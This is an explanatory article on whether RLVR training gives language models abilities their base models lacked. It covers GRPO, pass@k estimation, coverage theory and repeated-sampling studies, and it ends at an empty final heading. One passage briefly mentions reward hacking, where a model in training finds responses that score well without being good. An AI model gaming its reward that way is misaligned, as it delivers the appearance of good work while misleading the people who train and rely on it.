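# Does Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Give Language Models Abilities Their Base Models Lacked?

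## What reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards is, and what pass@k measures

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a large language model on its own attempts at problems whose answers a program can check. The model writes many answers to a mathematics question or programming exercise, the program marks each one right or wrong, and the training algorithm makes answers like the right ones more likely. Lambert and colleagues introduced the name in *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on a family of openly released models. The method is now used well beyond school mathematics, and Kyars's *What is RLVR?*, the opening of an online reference book, lists code, proofs, tools and agent environments among the sources of reward.

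Few researchers dispute that this training raises scores, but they disagree about where the gains come from. A model might learn to solve a problem it could not solve at all before, or it might go from solving a problem once in a hundred tries to solving it nearly every time. Average accuracy can rise by the same amount in both cases. Distinguishing them requires being precise about what a language model computes, how a training step changes it, and what pass@k, the usual metric, measures.

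### From tokens to responses

A language model handles text as a sequence of tokens: words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary, often of 100,000 entries or more. Given the text so far, the network computes a score for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of all the exponentials. A sampler draws one token, appends it to the text and repeats the procedure until the response ends. The probability of a whole response is therefore a product:

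P(response | prompt) = P(token 1 | prompt) × P(token 2 | prompt, token 1) × …

The sampler draws at random, so two runs on the same prompt usually give different responses. Whether a model can solve a problem therefore has no simple yes or no answer. Instead, the model has a success probability for each problem, which is the total probability of all the responses that a checker would accept.

A base model is a language model that has been pretrained to predict the next token in a vast body of text but has not undergone any reinforcement learning. Many RLVR runs begin from a different kind of model, such as one that engineers have fine-tuned on worked examples or distilled (trained to imitate a stronger model's responses). "Starting model" is a neutral term for the model from which a run begins.

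### One step of training

The program that checks a response is called the verifier. For grade-school word problems, the verifier in *Tulu 3* extracts the last number in the response and compares it with the answer key. For prompts that constrain the form of the answer, a separate function tests each type of constraint. A correct response earns a reward of 10, and any other response earns 0. For programming exercises, the natural verifier is a set of unit tests, which are small checks that run the code on known inputs.

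Earlier reinforcement learning for language models usually took its reward from a second neural network, trained to predict which responses people would prefer. The Chinese company DeepSeek avoided such networks for reasoning tasks in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) because it considered them prone to reward hacking, where the model in training finds responses that score well without being good. A verifier is harder to exploit, but it is crude, since it typically checks only the final answer and gives no reward for the quality of the reasoning.

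The most common algorithm is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, devised as a cheaper version of an older method. The older method trains an additional network to estimate how well a response should be expected to score. GRPO drops that network and compares each response with its siblings. The run that produced DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the model that DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning alone, gives a sense of the scale. Each step took 32 questions and sampled 16 complete responses, or rollouts, to each, 512 in all. A rule-based checker scored them for correctness and for keeping to a set format. The algorithm then converted each reward r_i within a group of G rollouts into an advantage:

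A_i = (r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_G)) / std(r_1, …, r_G)

Suppose the reward is 1 for a correct rollout and 0 for a wrong one, and 4 of 16 rollouts are correct. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct rollout gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If only one of the 16 is correct, its advantage is about +3.87 and the others get about −0.26. Training therefore reinforces a correct rollout more strongly when correct rollouts are rare in its group. When all 16 receive the same reward, every advantage is zero and the group provides no learning signal, which is why a popular variant, used for example in *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025), discards such groups.

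The algorithm next adjusts the model's weights to make the tokens in rollouts with a positive advantage more probable and those in rollouts with a negative advantage less probable. Every token in a rollout carries the same advantage, regardless of how much it contributed to the answer. Clipping limits the change by removing the incentive to move a token's probability beyond a set ratio of its old value within one update. An optional penalty, the KL term, also limits the change by growing as the model drifts from a reference copy of itself. DeepSeek set this penalty's coefficient very low, at 0.001, and *Reasoning Curriculum* omits the penalty to encourage exploration. The updated model then produces new rollouts, and the process repeats. DeepSeek-R1-Zero went through 10,400 steps, or about 5.3 million rollouts.

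No one shows the model a solution during this procedure. In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitates examples from outside, whereas here the algorithm reinforces only responses that the model itself generated. This does not establish that the training can only refine abilities the base model already had, because the rollouts at step 5,000 come from a model that 4,999 updates have already altered.

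### Counting successes over many samples

Pass@1, the average accuracy on single responses, cannot distinguish a new ability from an old one that has become more reliable, so researchers give each model many tries. Pass@k is the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled responses passes the verifier. The metric came from work on code generation. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021), which presented OpenAI's programming model Codex, introduced its standard form. Codex solved 28.8% of 164 hand-written programming problems with one sample per problem and 70.2% with 100.

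Three of those problems show why the rise occurs. A single sample from Codex passed their tests with probabilities of 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. If a sample succeeds with probability p, then k independent samples contain at least one success with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. With 100 samples, Codex is almost certain to solve each of the two easier problems at least once, and has about a 39% chance of solving the hardest.

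In practice nobody knows p. Drawing exactly k samples and looking for a success gives a noisy answer, so Chen and colleagues drew a larger number n (200 in their case, for k up to 100), counted the c correct ones, and computed for each problem

1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the chance that k responses picked at random from the n would all be wrong, and the benchmark score is the average of the whole expression over problems. The obvious shortcut, putting c/n in place of p in the earlier formula, is biased. For the hardest of the three problems, with 200 samples and k = 100, the shortcut would come out at about 33% on average, where the true value is 39%. The estimator above gets the average right.

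Pass@k assumes an oracle that picks out the correct response, so it does not measure how useful a model is to someone without a verifier. It also depends on the sampling temperature, which flattens or sharpens the token probabilities. Chen and colleagues found that one of their models did best at temperature 0.2 for k = 1 and 0.8 for k = 100, because varied responses help when only one has to be right. Comparing two models at a single temperature may therefore favour one of them at some values of k.

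Pass@k also counts lucky guesses as successes. Many of these studies use the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a school competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. A program that guessed uniformly at random would have a 64% chance of answering a given problem correctly at least once in 1,024 tries. Code is much less likely to pass a full set of unit tests by accident, so pass@k is more trustworthy for code.

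### Average accuracy up, pass@k down

Training can raise pass@1 while lowering pass@k. For example, a base model might solve problem A with probability 0.5 and problem B with probability 0.01. After RLVR, it might solve A with probability 0.95 and B with probability 0.

| Samples per problem (k) | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.5% | 47.5% |
| 4 | 48.8% | 50.0% |
| 5 | 50.9% | 50.0% |
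| 64 | 73.7% | 50.0% |
| 256 | 96.2% | 50.0% |

With one try per problem, the trained model scores nearly twice as high as the base model. The curves cross between four and five samples. By 256 samples, the base model has almost certainly solved A and has a 92% chance of having solved B, while the trained model still solves only one of the two problems. The trained model is the better choice for someone who needs a single answer, and the base model is better for someone with a verifier and computing time to spare. Both choices make sense even if the trained model learned nothing that the base model could not do.

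### Support, coverage and the sampling budget

The zero in that example is a simplification. A softmax gives every token a positive probability because an exponential is never zero. A response's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so every finite response that the generation rules permit also has a positive probability. The set of responses with probability above zero is the model's support. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026) assumes full support for all its models, and describes it as the reality for models with finite vocabularies and context windows. In this strict sense, RLVR cannot add a response to the support, because the base model's support already includes every permitted response.

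A base model gives every possible response a nonzero probability, but this doesn't settle whether reinforcement learning adds abilities. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, even a sampler that ignored the prompt and drew tokens uniformly would produce any particular response of 1,000 tokens with probability 10^−5000. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) concede in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that with an astronomically large k, blind sampling would find a correct solution to any problem. In practice, many evaluations, including theirs, use a sampler that keeps only the most probable tokens making up 95% of the total probability at each position, so many responses do have probability zero.

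Coverage is the set of problems that a model solves at least once within a stated number of samples. In *The Invisible Leash*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) calculate how high a model's success probability could be when every sample fails. If 8,192 independent samples contain no success, the 95% upper confidence bound on that probability is about 0.00037, or one in 2,700. The true probability could still be one in 10,000 or one in a trillion. A claim that the base model cannot solve a problem therefore means only that it did not solve it in the number of samples tried.

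### Where the question came from

The first sign that reinforcement learning might not add new abilities appeared in the paper that introduced GRPO. Shao and colleagues took a 7-billion-parameter model that they had already tuned on mathematical instructions and trained it further with GRPO, using 64 rollouts per question. Accuracy rose from 82.9% to 88.2% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems, and from 46.8% to 51.7% on the competition problems of the MATH benchmark. When they compared the models from before and after this training over many samples, the accuracy of the majority answer had improved but pass@k had not. They wrote that the gain seemed to come from raising the probability of correct responses that were already among the model's likely outputs, "rather than the enhancement of fundamental capabilities".

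Later authors trace the falling pass@k pattern to this result, though it matches the pattern only in part. The reward came from a learned network, not a verifier, and the comparison covered only one model and two benchmarks. Pass@k also failed to rise, which is a weaker result than a fall. Shao and colleagues suspected that their own recipe contributed, since it used only questions from the earlier tuning stage and a plain sampling method.

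Without DeepSeek-R1, this question might have received little attention. In January 2025, DeepSeek reported that applying reinforcement learning directly to a base model, without first training it on worked examples, had greatly improved its reasoning. The revised paper reports that pass@1 on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. During training, the model's responses grew longer, and it increasingly checked its work and tried alternative approaches. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* quotes a researcher who called the model "quite influential" in the field. If rewarding a model only for correct answers could improve it this much, it was important to know whether the training had created the ability or uncovered it.

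*DeepSeek-R1* can be read as saying either that reinforcement learning creates new abilities or that it draws out ones the base model already had. In its introduction, the paper describes novel reasoning capabilities emerging from unrestricted training. In its conclusion, it credits pretrained models with substantial potential for complex reasoning, and in an appendix it explains that the base model had already seen enough mathematics and code to generate plausible candidate solutions, from which reinforcement learning could pick out the good ones.

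Those two readings are now the two sides of the dispute. The reweighting view, which Yue and colleagues set out in April 2025 after comparing many models before and after training, is that RLVR raises the probability of correct responses that the starting model could already produce at a practical budget, and that the trained model often fails on other problems it used to solve. *Sparse but Critical* (2026) reports a similar finding about single tokens, that even where the trained and base models diverge most, training rarely promotes a token that was highly improbable under the base model. The expansion view is that training yields solutions to problems that the starting model did not solve at the same budget. Wen, Liu and colleagues defend this view in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2026), and argue that pass@k in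 mathematics hides the gain by counting the base model's lucky guesses as solutions.

Some of the disagreement is about what counts as a new ability. Suppose the base model solves a problem once in a million samples and the trained model solves it three times in ten. With 1,024 samples, the base model has a 0.1% chance of at least one success, so almost every experiment would record a new ability, even though the base model already had a small chance of solving the problem. Once the definitions are fixed, the remaining question is how far, and by what route, training can raise a success probability that starts out that small. If it can't, pretraining limits what RLVR can achieve, and sampling from the base model many times and checking the answers with a verifier would find most of what RLVR finds. If it can, further reinforcement learning may lead a model to solutions that no practical amount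 of sampling from the base model would find.

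## What theory says reward can and cannot change

If we ignore the resources required, reward could in principle raise any success probability above zero, even one in a million, to near certainty. The limits theorists have proved concern those resources, chiefly the number of responses a learner must sample before it finds a correct one.

### The ideal update

Take a single problem, and let q be the starting model's distribution over responses to it. The reward R(y) is 1 if the verifier accepts response y and 0 otherwise. In an appendix to *The Invisible Leash*, Wu and colleagues work out which new distribution π would be best if a trainer could choose any distribution at all but paid a penalty for leaving q. The quantity to maximise is

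(average of R under π) − (1/β) × KL(π ‖ q)

KL(π ‖ q), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(π(y)/q(y)) over responses drawn from π. It is zero when the two distributions match and positive otherwise. A larger β means a weaker penalty. The unique best choice is

π*(y) = q(y) × exp(βR(y)) / Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The proof needs only one substitution. Rearranging the formula gives q(y) = Z × π*(y) × exp(−βR(y)). Putting this into the penalty cancels the reward and leaves (log Z − KL(π ‖ π*)) / β. Z does not depend on π, so this expression is largest when the divergence is zero, which happens only when π equals π*.

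Because R is either 0 or 1, the update multiplies every correct response's probability by exp(β)/Z and every wrong one's by 1/Z. If the correct responses have total probability c under q, then Z = 1 − c + c × exp(β), and the new success probability is

c × exp(β) / (1 − c + c × exp(β))

Suppose exp(β) = 1,000 and the starting model solves the problem once in a thousand tries, so c = 0.001. Then Z is 1.999 and the new success probability is 1/1.999, or about 0.5. Each correct response becomes about 500 times as likely, and each wrong response about half as likely.

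The update multiplies the probability of every correct response by the same factor, so the proportions among them stay fixed. If the model found an algebraic solution with probability 0.0009 and a geometric one with probability 0.0001, it now finds them with probabilities of about 0.45 and 0.05, still nine to one. The verifier also accepts faulty reasoning that happens to end in the right answer, so the probability of that reasoning rises 500-fold too. This update alone therefore cannot improve the ratio of sound to faulty solutions among the responses the verifier accepts.

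Pass@k cannot fall either, because the multiplier for correct responses is never below 1 and so the success probability never drops. With exp(β) fixed at 1,000, the effect depends heavily on where the problem starts:

| Success probability before | Success probability after | Pass@1,024 before | Pass@1,024 after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.99 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.001 | 0.50 | 64% | 100% |
| 0.000001 | 0.001 | 0.1% | 64% |
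| 0.000000001 | 0.000001 | 0.0001% | 0.1% |

In the third row, an experiment with 1,024 samples would probably show expansion, even though the update only multiplied probabilities that were already nonzero. Expansion measured at a practical sampling budget is therefore compatible with reweighting in the strictest mathematical sense.

If the trainer makes the new model the reference and applies the same multiplier again, the chance of solving the one-in-a-million problem rises from 0.001 to 0.5, and a third round raises it to 0.999. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives the general rate. After t exact rounds, the gap between the model's average reward and the best possible is at most log(C)/(βt), where C is the average over problems of 1/c. Because the bound depends on the logarithm of C, guaranteeing the same gap takes only twice as many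 rounds for a set of one-in-a-million problems as for a set of one-in-a-thousand problems.

### Why the ideal update cannot explain lost problems

Trained models fail on some problems that their starting models solved, and Wu and colleagues count more such losses than gains. The ideal update never lowers a success probability, so it cannot cause these losses. But it assumes that the trainer knows the reward of every possible response, adjusts the model on each problem separately and reaches the optimum exactly. When coverage is lost, at least one of these assumptions must have failed, because the trainer had only finite samples, many problems share parameters, or the algorithm missed the optimum.

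Actual runs stop far from the optimum. DeepSeek's penalty coefficient of 0.001 corresponds roughly to β = 1,000, since the rest of its objective only roughly matches the one above. The multiplier exp(1,000) has 435 digits. A run that reached that optimum would solve practically every problem that its starting model had any realistic chance of solving. A run's result therefore depends mostly on the path the algorithm takes.

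Many RLVR recipes also drop the penalty for departing from the base model, which removes the reason to keep that model's proportions among correct responses. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that every distribution containing only correct responses then earns the maximum reward of 1. A model that always writes the same correct solution scores as well as one that spreads its probability over all correct solutions as the base model did. As the penalty shrinks towards zero, the optimal distribution approaches the base model's distribution restricted to correct responses. At exactly zero, the objective no longer favours that distribution over any other that contains only correct responses.

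In practice, the algorithm breaks the tie. REINFORCE, the basic method from which GRPO descends, follows the gradient of the average reward. In the simplest setting, each response has its own adjustable score and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Each score then changes at the rate

π(y) × (R(y) − average reward)

The factor π(y) favours responses that are already common. If one correct solution has probability 0.09 and another 0.01, the score of the first rises nine times as fast, and the gap between them widens. Losing the rarer solution does not lower pass@k on this problem as long as the common one remains, but it may lower pass@k on another problem that requires the rarer method.

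With graded rewards, the same tendency can make the best response less likely. Suppose the best response has a reward of 1 and a probability of 0.05, a slightly worse one has a reward of 0.9 and a probability of 0.9, and a bad one has a reward of 0 and a probability of 0.05. The average reward is 0.86. The best response's score rises at a rate of 0.05 × 0.14 = 0.007, while the slightly worse one's rises at 0.9 × 0.04 = 0.036. Because probabilities must sum to 1, the best response's probability falls.

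Huang and colleagues prove that REINFORCE can make the optimal response exponentially unlikely while the average reward keeps rising. In their single-prompt problem, this happens even though the base model gives that response a probability of at least one in six. Training then stalls on a long plateau, because a response that the model almost never produces contributes almost nothing to the gradient. The failure occurs with exact gradients and separate scores for every response, so it is not caused by sampling noise or interference between problems. A KL penalty towards the base model does not prevent the collapse if it is weak enough to permit real improvement.

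As a remedy, they analyse periodically resetting the reference to the latest version of the model, which lets the model keep improving under a strong penalty. If each round comes close enough to its ideal update, then on most prompts the model produces optimal responses at least half as often as the base model did throughout training. Some practical recipes, including DeepSeek's, already use such resets.

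This theorem's construction depends on a reward that ranks responses more finely than right and wrong, so it does not carry over directly to RLVR. With a reward of 0 or 1, the average reward on a problem is the probability of solving it. If each problem had its own parameters, small enough exact gradient steps could only raise that probability. So when a model trained with a purely binary reward can no longer solve some problems, this points to finite samples, shared parameters or overly large steps. But many recipes add rewards for format or length, which make the total reward graded again.

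### A group with no success gives no gradient

Computing the exact gradient would require summing over every possible response. A real run estimates it from a handful of rollouts, and when successes are rare, the estimate is usually zero.

If all eight rollouts in a GRPO group are wrong, every advantage is zero, as in any group with equal rewards. GRPO penalises a response only for scoring below the group average, so the model does not learn to avoid those wrong answers. The same is true of plain REINFORCE when wrong answers earn zero reward, since it multiplies each response's gradient by its reward. A KL penalty, where the recipe includes one, still pulls the model, but only back towards the reference model.

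If a model solves a problem with probability 0.001, a group of eight rollouts contains at least one success with probability 1 − 0.999^8, or about 0.8%. The trainer would have to sample about 125 groups on that problem, on average, to get one that provides any signal. At a probability of one in a million, it would need about 125,000 groups. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training used 5.3 million rollouts. If the model's chance of success had been one in a million on every question throughout training, about five of those rollouts would have been correct. At one in a thousand, about 5,300 would have been.

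A low success probability therefore slows sampled training far more than it slows the ideal update. If the probability drops from one in a thousand to one in a million, the ideal update needs twice as many rounds, but sampled training needs a thousand times as many rollouts to get a first success. Larger groups of rollouts help only in proportion to their size. Partial credit, such as a reward for each unit test passed, can restore a gradient when no rollout fully succeeds.

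Finite sampling also produces a cruder form of the favouritism described above. Suppose a model uses one correct method for a problem with probability 0.09 and another with probability 0.001. A group of eight samples contains the common method 53% of the time and the rare one 0.8% of the time. In most groups that provide a signal, training reinforces only the common method, and some of the probability that method gains comes from the rare one.

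A problem that the model has never solved can still become easier, but only through updates from other problems. The model uses the same weights for every problem, so training on those it sometimes solves may improve a step that the unsolved one also needs. Once the chance of solving that problem reaches about one in a thousand, the groups of answers sampled for it start to provide a training signal.

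### What zero successes prove

The same arithmetic limits what an experimenter can conclude from failures. If a model's true success probability on a problem is u, then n independent samples all fail with probability (1 − u)^n. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for u gives the 95% upper confidence bound:

u = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is close to 3/n

This formula gives the earlier figure of 0.00037 for 8,192 failures. For the 256 samples that smaller studies use, the bound is about 0.012, or just over one success in a hundred tries. Ruling out a success probability of one in a million would take about 3 million failed samples on a single problem.

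These bounds are loose enough to matter for the dispute. A model with a success probability of 0.00037 would have a 5% chance of failing all 8,192 times. The ideal update with exp(β) = 1,000 would raise the model's success probability to about 27%, and the problem would look newly solved. A training run could also realistically find a correct response, since 8,192 rollouts would contain about three successes on average.

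The bound also applies to apparent losses. If a starting model solves a problem once in 256 tries and the trained model fails all 256, the probability of success may have fallen a lot, a little or not at all. Counts over many problems are more informative than any single case because, if both models are equally able, chance alone should produce about as many apparent gains as losses.

### Why pretraining tends to leave rare solutions within reach

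If training can amplify only what the model sometimes samples, its success depends heavily on the base model. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) ask in *The Coverage Principle* why pretraining, which only teaches a model to predict the next token, should make correct solutions common enough for later training to find.

They define coverage by comparing a model's probabilities with those of a target distribution of good responses, instead of by listing solved problems. The model's coverage profile at N is the share of responses drawn from the target that are at least N times less likely under the model than under the target, so a smaller value is better. If a proof has probability 0.2 under the target and 0.0001 under the model, the ratio is 2,000, so the proof counts as missing at N = 1,000 and as covered at N = 4,000.

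The coverage profile matters for best-of-N sampling, in which the model writes N responses and a scorer keeps the best. With a perfect verifier, the success rate of best-of-N is pass@N. Chen and colleagues prove that, up to constant factors, the profile determines how far best-of-N falls short of the target, so good coverage is both necessary and sufficient for this method. Their abstract extends the claim to post-training in general, but the body of the paper describes coverage only as "thought to be necessary" for methods like GRPO. Good coverage is not sufficient for every algorithm. In Huang and colleagues' construction, best-of-N finds the optimal response within a few tries, while REINFORCE needs exponentially many steps.

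The shape of the pretraining loss encourages coverage. The loss on a text is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives it, so giving a training text N times too little probability adds log N to the loss. A model that did this to many texts would fit the data noticeably worse than the true distribution does, so maximum-likelihood training would not select it. The theorem shows that the share of responses given far too little probability shrinks as the amount of data grows. The main term of the error bound is also divided by log N, so it shrinks as the sampling budget N grows.

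A model can have this good coverage and still have a poor average loss. Suppose one response in a thousand in the true distribution is of a rare kind and the training data contain 500 examples. There is a 61% chance that none of the 500 is of that kind. A model that copies the observed frequencies would then give that kind zero probability, making the KL divergence from the true distribution infinite. The coverage profile would be only 0.001, because the model covers everything else well. The divergence can also grow in proportion to response length when the coverage profile does not. When Chen and colleagues trained small models on a graph-reasoning task, the divergence kept improving during training while coverage sometimes got worse, and coverage predicted pass@N better than the divergence did at large N.

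None of this creates coverage of tasks that are missing from the data. If a tenth of the relevant responses in the data are correct, a model that covers the data well also covers correct responses, with about ten times the error. If none are correct, the theorem does not guarantee coverage of correct responses. The theorem also assumes that some setting of the model's parameters reproduces the data distribution exactly. Ordinary stochastic gradient descent is less reliable than the idealised procedure, and in the worst case its coverage deteriorates as responses get longer. In the analysis, normalising the gradients removes this dependence on length.

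### The cost of finding a hidden response

Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, find that searching deliberately for good responses, rather than relying on the base model to produce them by chance, can reduce the number of responses a learner has to check but cannot in general reduce the number it has to generate.

Their learner can request samples from the base model, or from any adjusted version of it, and can ask for the reward of what it receives. They count the two kinds of request separately. Their measure of the base model's quality is the coverage coefficient:

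C = the largest value of π*(y)/q(y) over all prompts and responses

Here π* is again the best distribution under a KL penalty, so for a binary reward C is the multiplier from the ideal update. In the earlier example, with a success probability of 0.001 and exp(β) = 1,000, it is about 500. In the simplified form of their lower bound, the number of samples that any algorithm needs is at least of the order of

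min{C, exp(β × R_max)}

where R_max is the range of the reward. (Their own β is the inverse of the one used here.) The exponential term is there because a strong penalty caps how much any response can gain, and so how much the learner has to find.

In the proof, only one of many possible responses is good. The base model rarely produces it, and an adjusted version produces it often only if the adjustment points almost exactly in the right direction. The learner can find the response by searching through directions, whose number grows exponentially with the number of features, or by drawing roughly C samples from the base model. It could also check the reward of a fixed fraction of all possible responses, but text has far too many for this to be feasible.

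The number of reward checks need not depend on C. For XPO, an earlier algorithm that explores actively, it depends instead on the number of features and the desired accuracy, though nobody knows how to run XPO efficiently. Foster and colleagues add an algorithm, SpannerSampling, that needs few checks and a number of samples polynomial in C. Needing few checks helps when each one requires a laboratory test or a day of an expert's time. In RLVR on mathematics, a check often only compares two numbers, and generating the response takes most of the computation, so the lower bound applies to the more demanding step.

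*Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion for algorithms closer to the ones in use. The paper assumes that each prompt has exactly one correct response. If the base model gives that response with probability α, a variant of policy gradient can raise the probability to 1 − ε with a number of reward queries that grows as 1/α + 1/ε. No algorithm can do much better in the worst case. If the base model does no better than random guessing, the number of queries grows as k^N, where k is the number of tokens in the vocabulary and N is the number of tokens in the response.

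If a checker can confirm after every token whether the response is correct so far, the worst-case number of queries falls from about k^N to about N × k. For a vocabulary of 10 tokens and a response of 20 tokens, that is 200 queries instead of 10^20, ignoring factors common to both. The base model then needs only a reasonable chance of producing the next correct token after a correct beginning. The exponential barrier therefore comes from rewarding only the finished response. But reliable checks of intermediate steps are much harder to obtain than checks of final answers, so RLVR mostly does without them.

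### Which assumptions real training breaks

Both lower bounds assume a simplified learner whose features, the internal quantities the network computes from a text, are frozen. Training adjusts only how the last layer weighs them. Foster and colleagues cite some evidence that fine-tuning large models behaves roughly this way. However, RLVR usually updates every layer, and the theorems do not cover the possibility that a long run could change the features themselves, perhaps making it easy to single out a response that used to be hard to distinguish.

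The bounds also describe worst cases. They show that some problems exist on which no algorithm can do better, and the proofs construct those problems so that nothing else the learner sees reveals the answer. In mathematics and programming, by contrast, a hard problem usually shares steps with easier ones, and a model that becomes reliable at those steps may find the whole solution far more often than its base model did. If a solution needs ten steps, and each succeeds independently with probability 0.25, the whole solution succeeds about once in a million tries. If practice on easier problems raises each step's probability to 0.5, the whole solution succeeds about once in a thousand tries, which is often enough for RLVR to begin to reward it directly.

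Shared parameters make this possible, but they also remove the guarantee that performance won't fall on any problem. An update that favours a short, direct style because it earns reward on most problems can make a long case analysis less likely on the few problems that need one. Reward does not counteract this if those problems are missing from the training set or if their groups of sampled answers contain no successes.

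## Repeated-sampling comparisons of models before and after training

The most direct way to test whether RLVR lets a model solve problems it couldn't solve before is to sample many responses from the model before and after training and count the problems each version solves. Yue and colleagues did this for mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. They found that the trained model solves more problems when each model gets one try, but the starting model catches up and usually moves ahead between tens and hundreds of tries. Their paper was a best paper runner-up at NeurIPS 2025. Wen and colleagues wrote the most detailed reply, which disputes how the paper counts successes in mathematics.

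### Models, benchmarks and sampling

For mathematics, Yue and colleagues used models that other groups had already trained and released. Most came from SimpleRL-Zoo, an open project that applied GRPO to Alibaba's Qwen2.5 base models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and to Meta's LLaMA-3.1 with 8 billion. Its training problems came from GSM8K and MATH, and the reward depended only on the final answer. The study also included Oat-Zero-7B and DAPO-Qwen-32B, which were known for high scores on AIME24, the 30 problems from the 2024 competition. Every run started from a base model, so any difference between the two curves comes from reinforcement learning alone.

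The test problems ranged from GSM8K to AIME24. The sets between them were MATH500 (500 problems from MATH), AMC23 (an easier competition than the AIME), an Olympiad collection, and Minerva, which includes many physics problems with free-form answers. Both models in each pair sampled at temperature 0.6, with up to 16,384 tokens per response.

Neither model saw worked examples in its prompt. Researchers usually include examples because base models often produce badly formatted or nonsensical text without them. Leaving them out handicapped the base models, so the omission can't explain why they scored higher at large k.

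The largest k was 128 for most benchmarks and 1,024 for AIME24 and AMC23. The researchers drew only that many samples per problem, so pass@k at the largest k is simply the share of problems with at least one correct sample. The curves are therefore noisiest at the largest values of k, where the base model's lead appears. On AIME24, a single problem changes the score by 3.3 percentage points.

### Where the curves cross

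On the mathematics benchmarks, the trained models scored higher at k = 1, but the base models improved faster as k increased and overtook them. On Minerva, the 32-billion-parameter base model led its trained counterpart by about 9 percentage points at k = 128. On AIME24, the two stronger trained models led their base models by nearly 30 points at k = 1 but were behind at the largest k tested.

For programming, the team tested a model trained for 832 steps on 12,000 exercises with Code-R1, an open training recipe, and DeepCoder-14B, then the strongest openly released coding model trained with this kind of reinforcement learning. Neither run started from a base model. Code-R1 started from an instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B, and DeepCoder from a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The main benchmark was a version of LiveCodeBench with 279 competition problems from August 2024 to January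 2025. The pattern matched the one in mathematics. Yue and colleagues report on their project page that the trained model's curve levelled off while the starting model's was still rising at k = 128.

To test visual reasoning, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that accepts images, was trained on geometry problems and tested on two sets of illustrated mathematics questions with the multiple-choice ones removed. The starting model again covered more problems than the trained one at large k.

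Pass@128 is roughly the share of problems on which a model's success probability exceeds about one in a hundred, since a problem it solves once in 128 tries on average has a 63% chance of at least one success in 128 samples. If the curves have crossed and the base model leads at pass@128, more problems fell below that level during training than rose above it. The crossing shows only the net change. A trained model that gained 5 problems out of 100 and lost 14 would trail by 9 points, as would one that gained none and lost 9, and you could not tell the two apart from the curves alone.

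A crossing is therefore good evidence of lost coverage but weak evidence that the base model sets an upper limit on what training can achieve. Yue and colleagues argue for that limit in their paper, writing that the trained models' reasoning remains "bounded by" the base model. But on the project page, when asked whether they claim that reinforcement learning can't take reasoning beyond the base model, they say they are "not making such a strong claim" and that larger models and more data could change the outcome.

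They also suggest how rare a solution can be before training will miss it. If the base model finds a correct answer once in 10,000 or 100,000 tries, training might find it with millions of samples, but at one in 10 billion it almost certainly would not. Their main comparisons used at most 1,024 samples, which would usually miss solutions as rare as one in 100,000. If training had amplified many solutions that rare, those problems would have appeared to be solved only after training, and almost none did.

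### Problem by problem

The claim that training adds nothing depends on which problems each model solved. Yue and colleagues plotted the number of Minerva problems at each level of accuracy for Qwen2.5-7B. After training, more problems had accuracies near 1 and fewer had low accuracies such as 0.1 or 0.2, as expected from reweighting. But more problems also had an accuracy of exactly zero.

They also list which problems each model solved on two benchmarks. On AIME24, the base model solved 23 of the 30 problems and the trained model solved 19, all among those 23. In one stretch of about 50 LiveCodeBench problems, the starting model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, including one that the starting model had missed. Across the two lists, the trained model therefore gained one problem and lost eight. If the models were equally able, so that each change was as likely to be a gain as a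 loss, a split at least this uneven would occur about 4% of the time. The losses are probably real, but nine problems are too few to show how rare gains are. Studies of longer runs have made such problem-by-problem counts on much larger sets.

The number of samples also mattered in a comparison involving AceReason-Nemotron-7B, a model trained by RLVR from a distilled one. Its developers reported that it solved four AIME24 problems on which its starting model had failed in 64 tries. After 64 failures, a success probability of up to about 4.6% per try is still possible at 95% confidence. When Yue and colleagues sampled the starting model further, it solved three of the four problems within 1,024 samples and the last after 5,120. Random guessing would almost certainly have produced the right answer in 5,120 tries too, so the researchers also published correct worked solutions by the starting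 model for these problems.

### The perplexity test

A model could solve the same problems as its base model by different reasoning. To check, Yue and colleagues measured how predictable the trained model's responses were to the base model, using perplexity. For a response of T tokens,

perplexity = exp(−(1/T) × sum of log P(token | everything before it))

The researchers picked two AIME24 problems at random and drew 16 responses to each from Qwen2.5-7B and 16 from its trained version. They then computed the base model's perplexity on all the responses. A perplexity of 1 means the model predicts every token with certainty, and a perplexity of 2 means it is on average as uncertain as a coin flip. The trained model's responses fell at the low end of the range for the base model's own responses, so they resembled what the base model already tends to write.

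Reweighting would produce this result, but the result is only weak evidence that training added no new solutions. The test covered only two problems, and perplexity averages over the whole response. Suppose a 1,000-token solution depends on one unusual step, and the base model would choose the first token of that step once in a million times. That token raises the perplexity of the whole response by only about 1.4%, too little to notice given the ordinary variation between responses, yet the base model would almost never write the solution. The test can therefore show that the trained model writes in a style similar to the base model's, but not that the base model would find the same decisive steps in a practical number of samples.

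### Six algorithms compared

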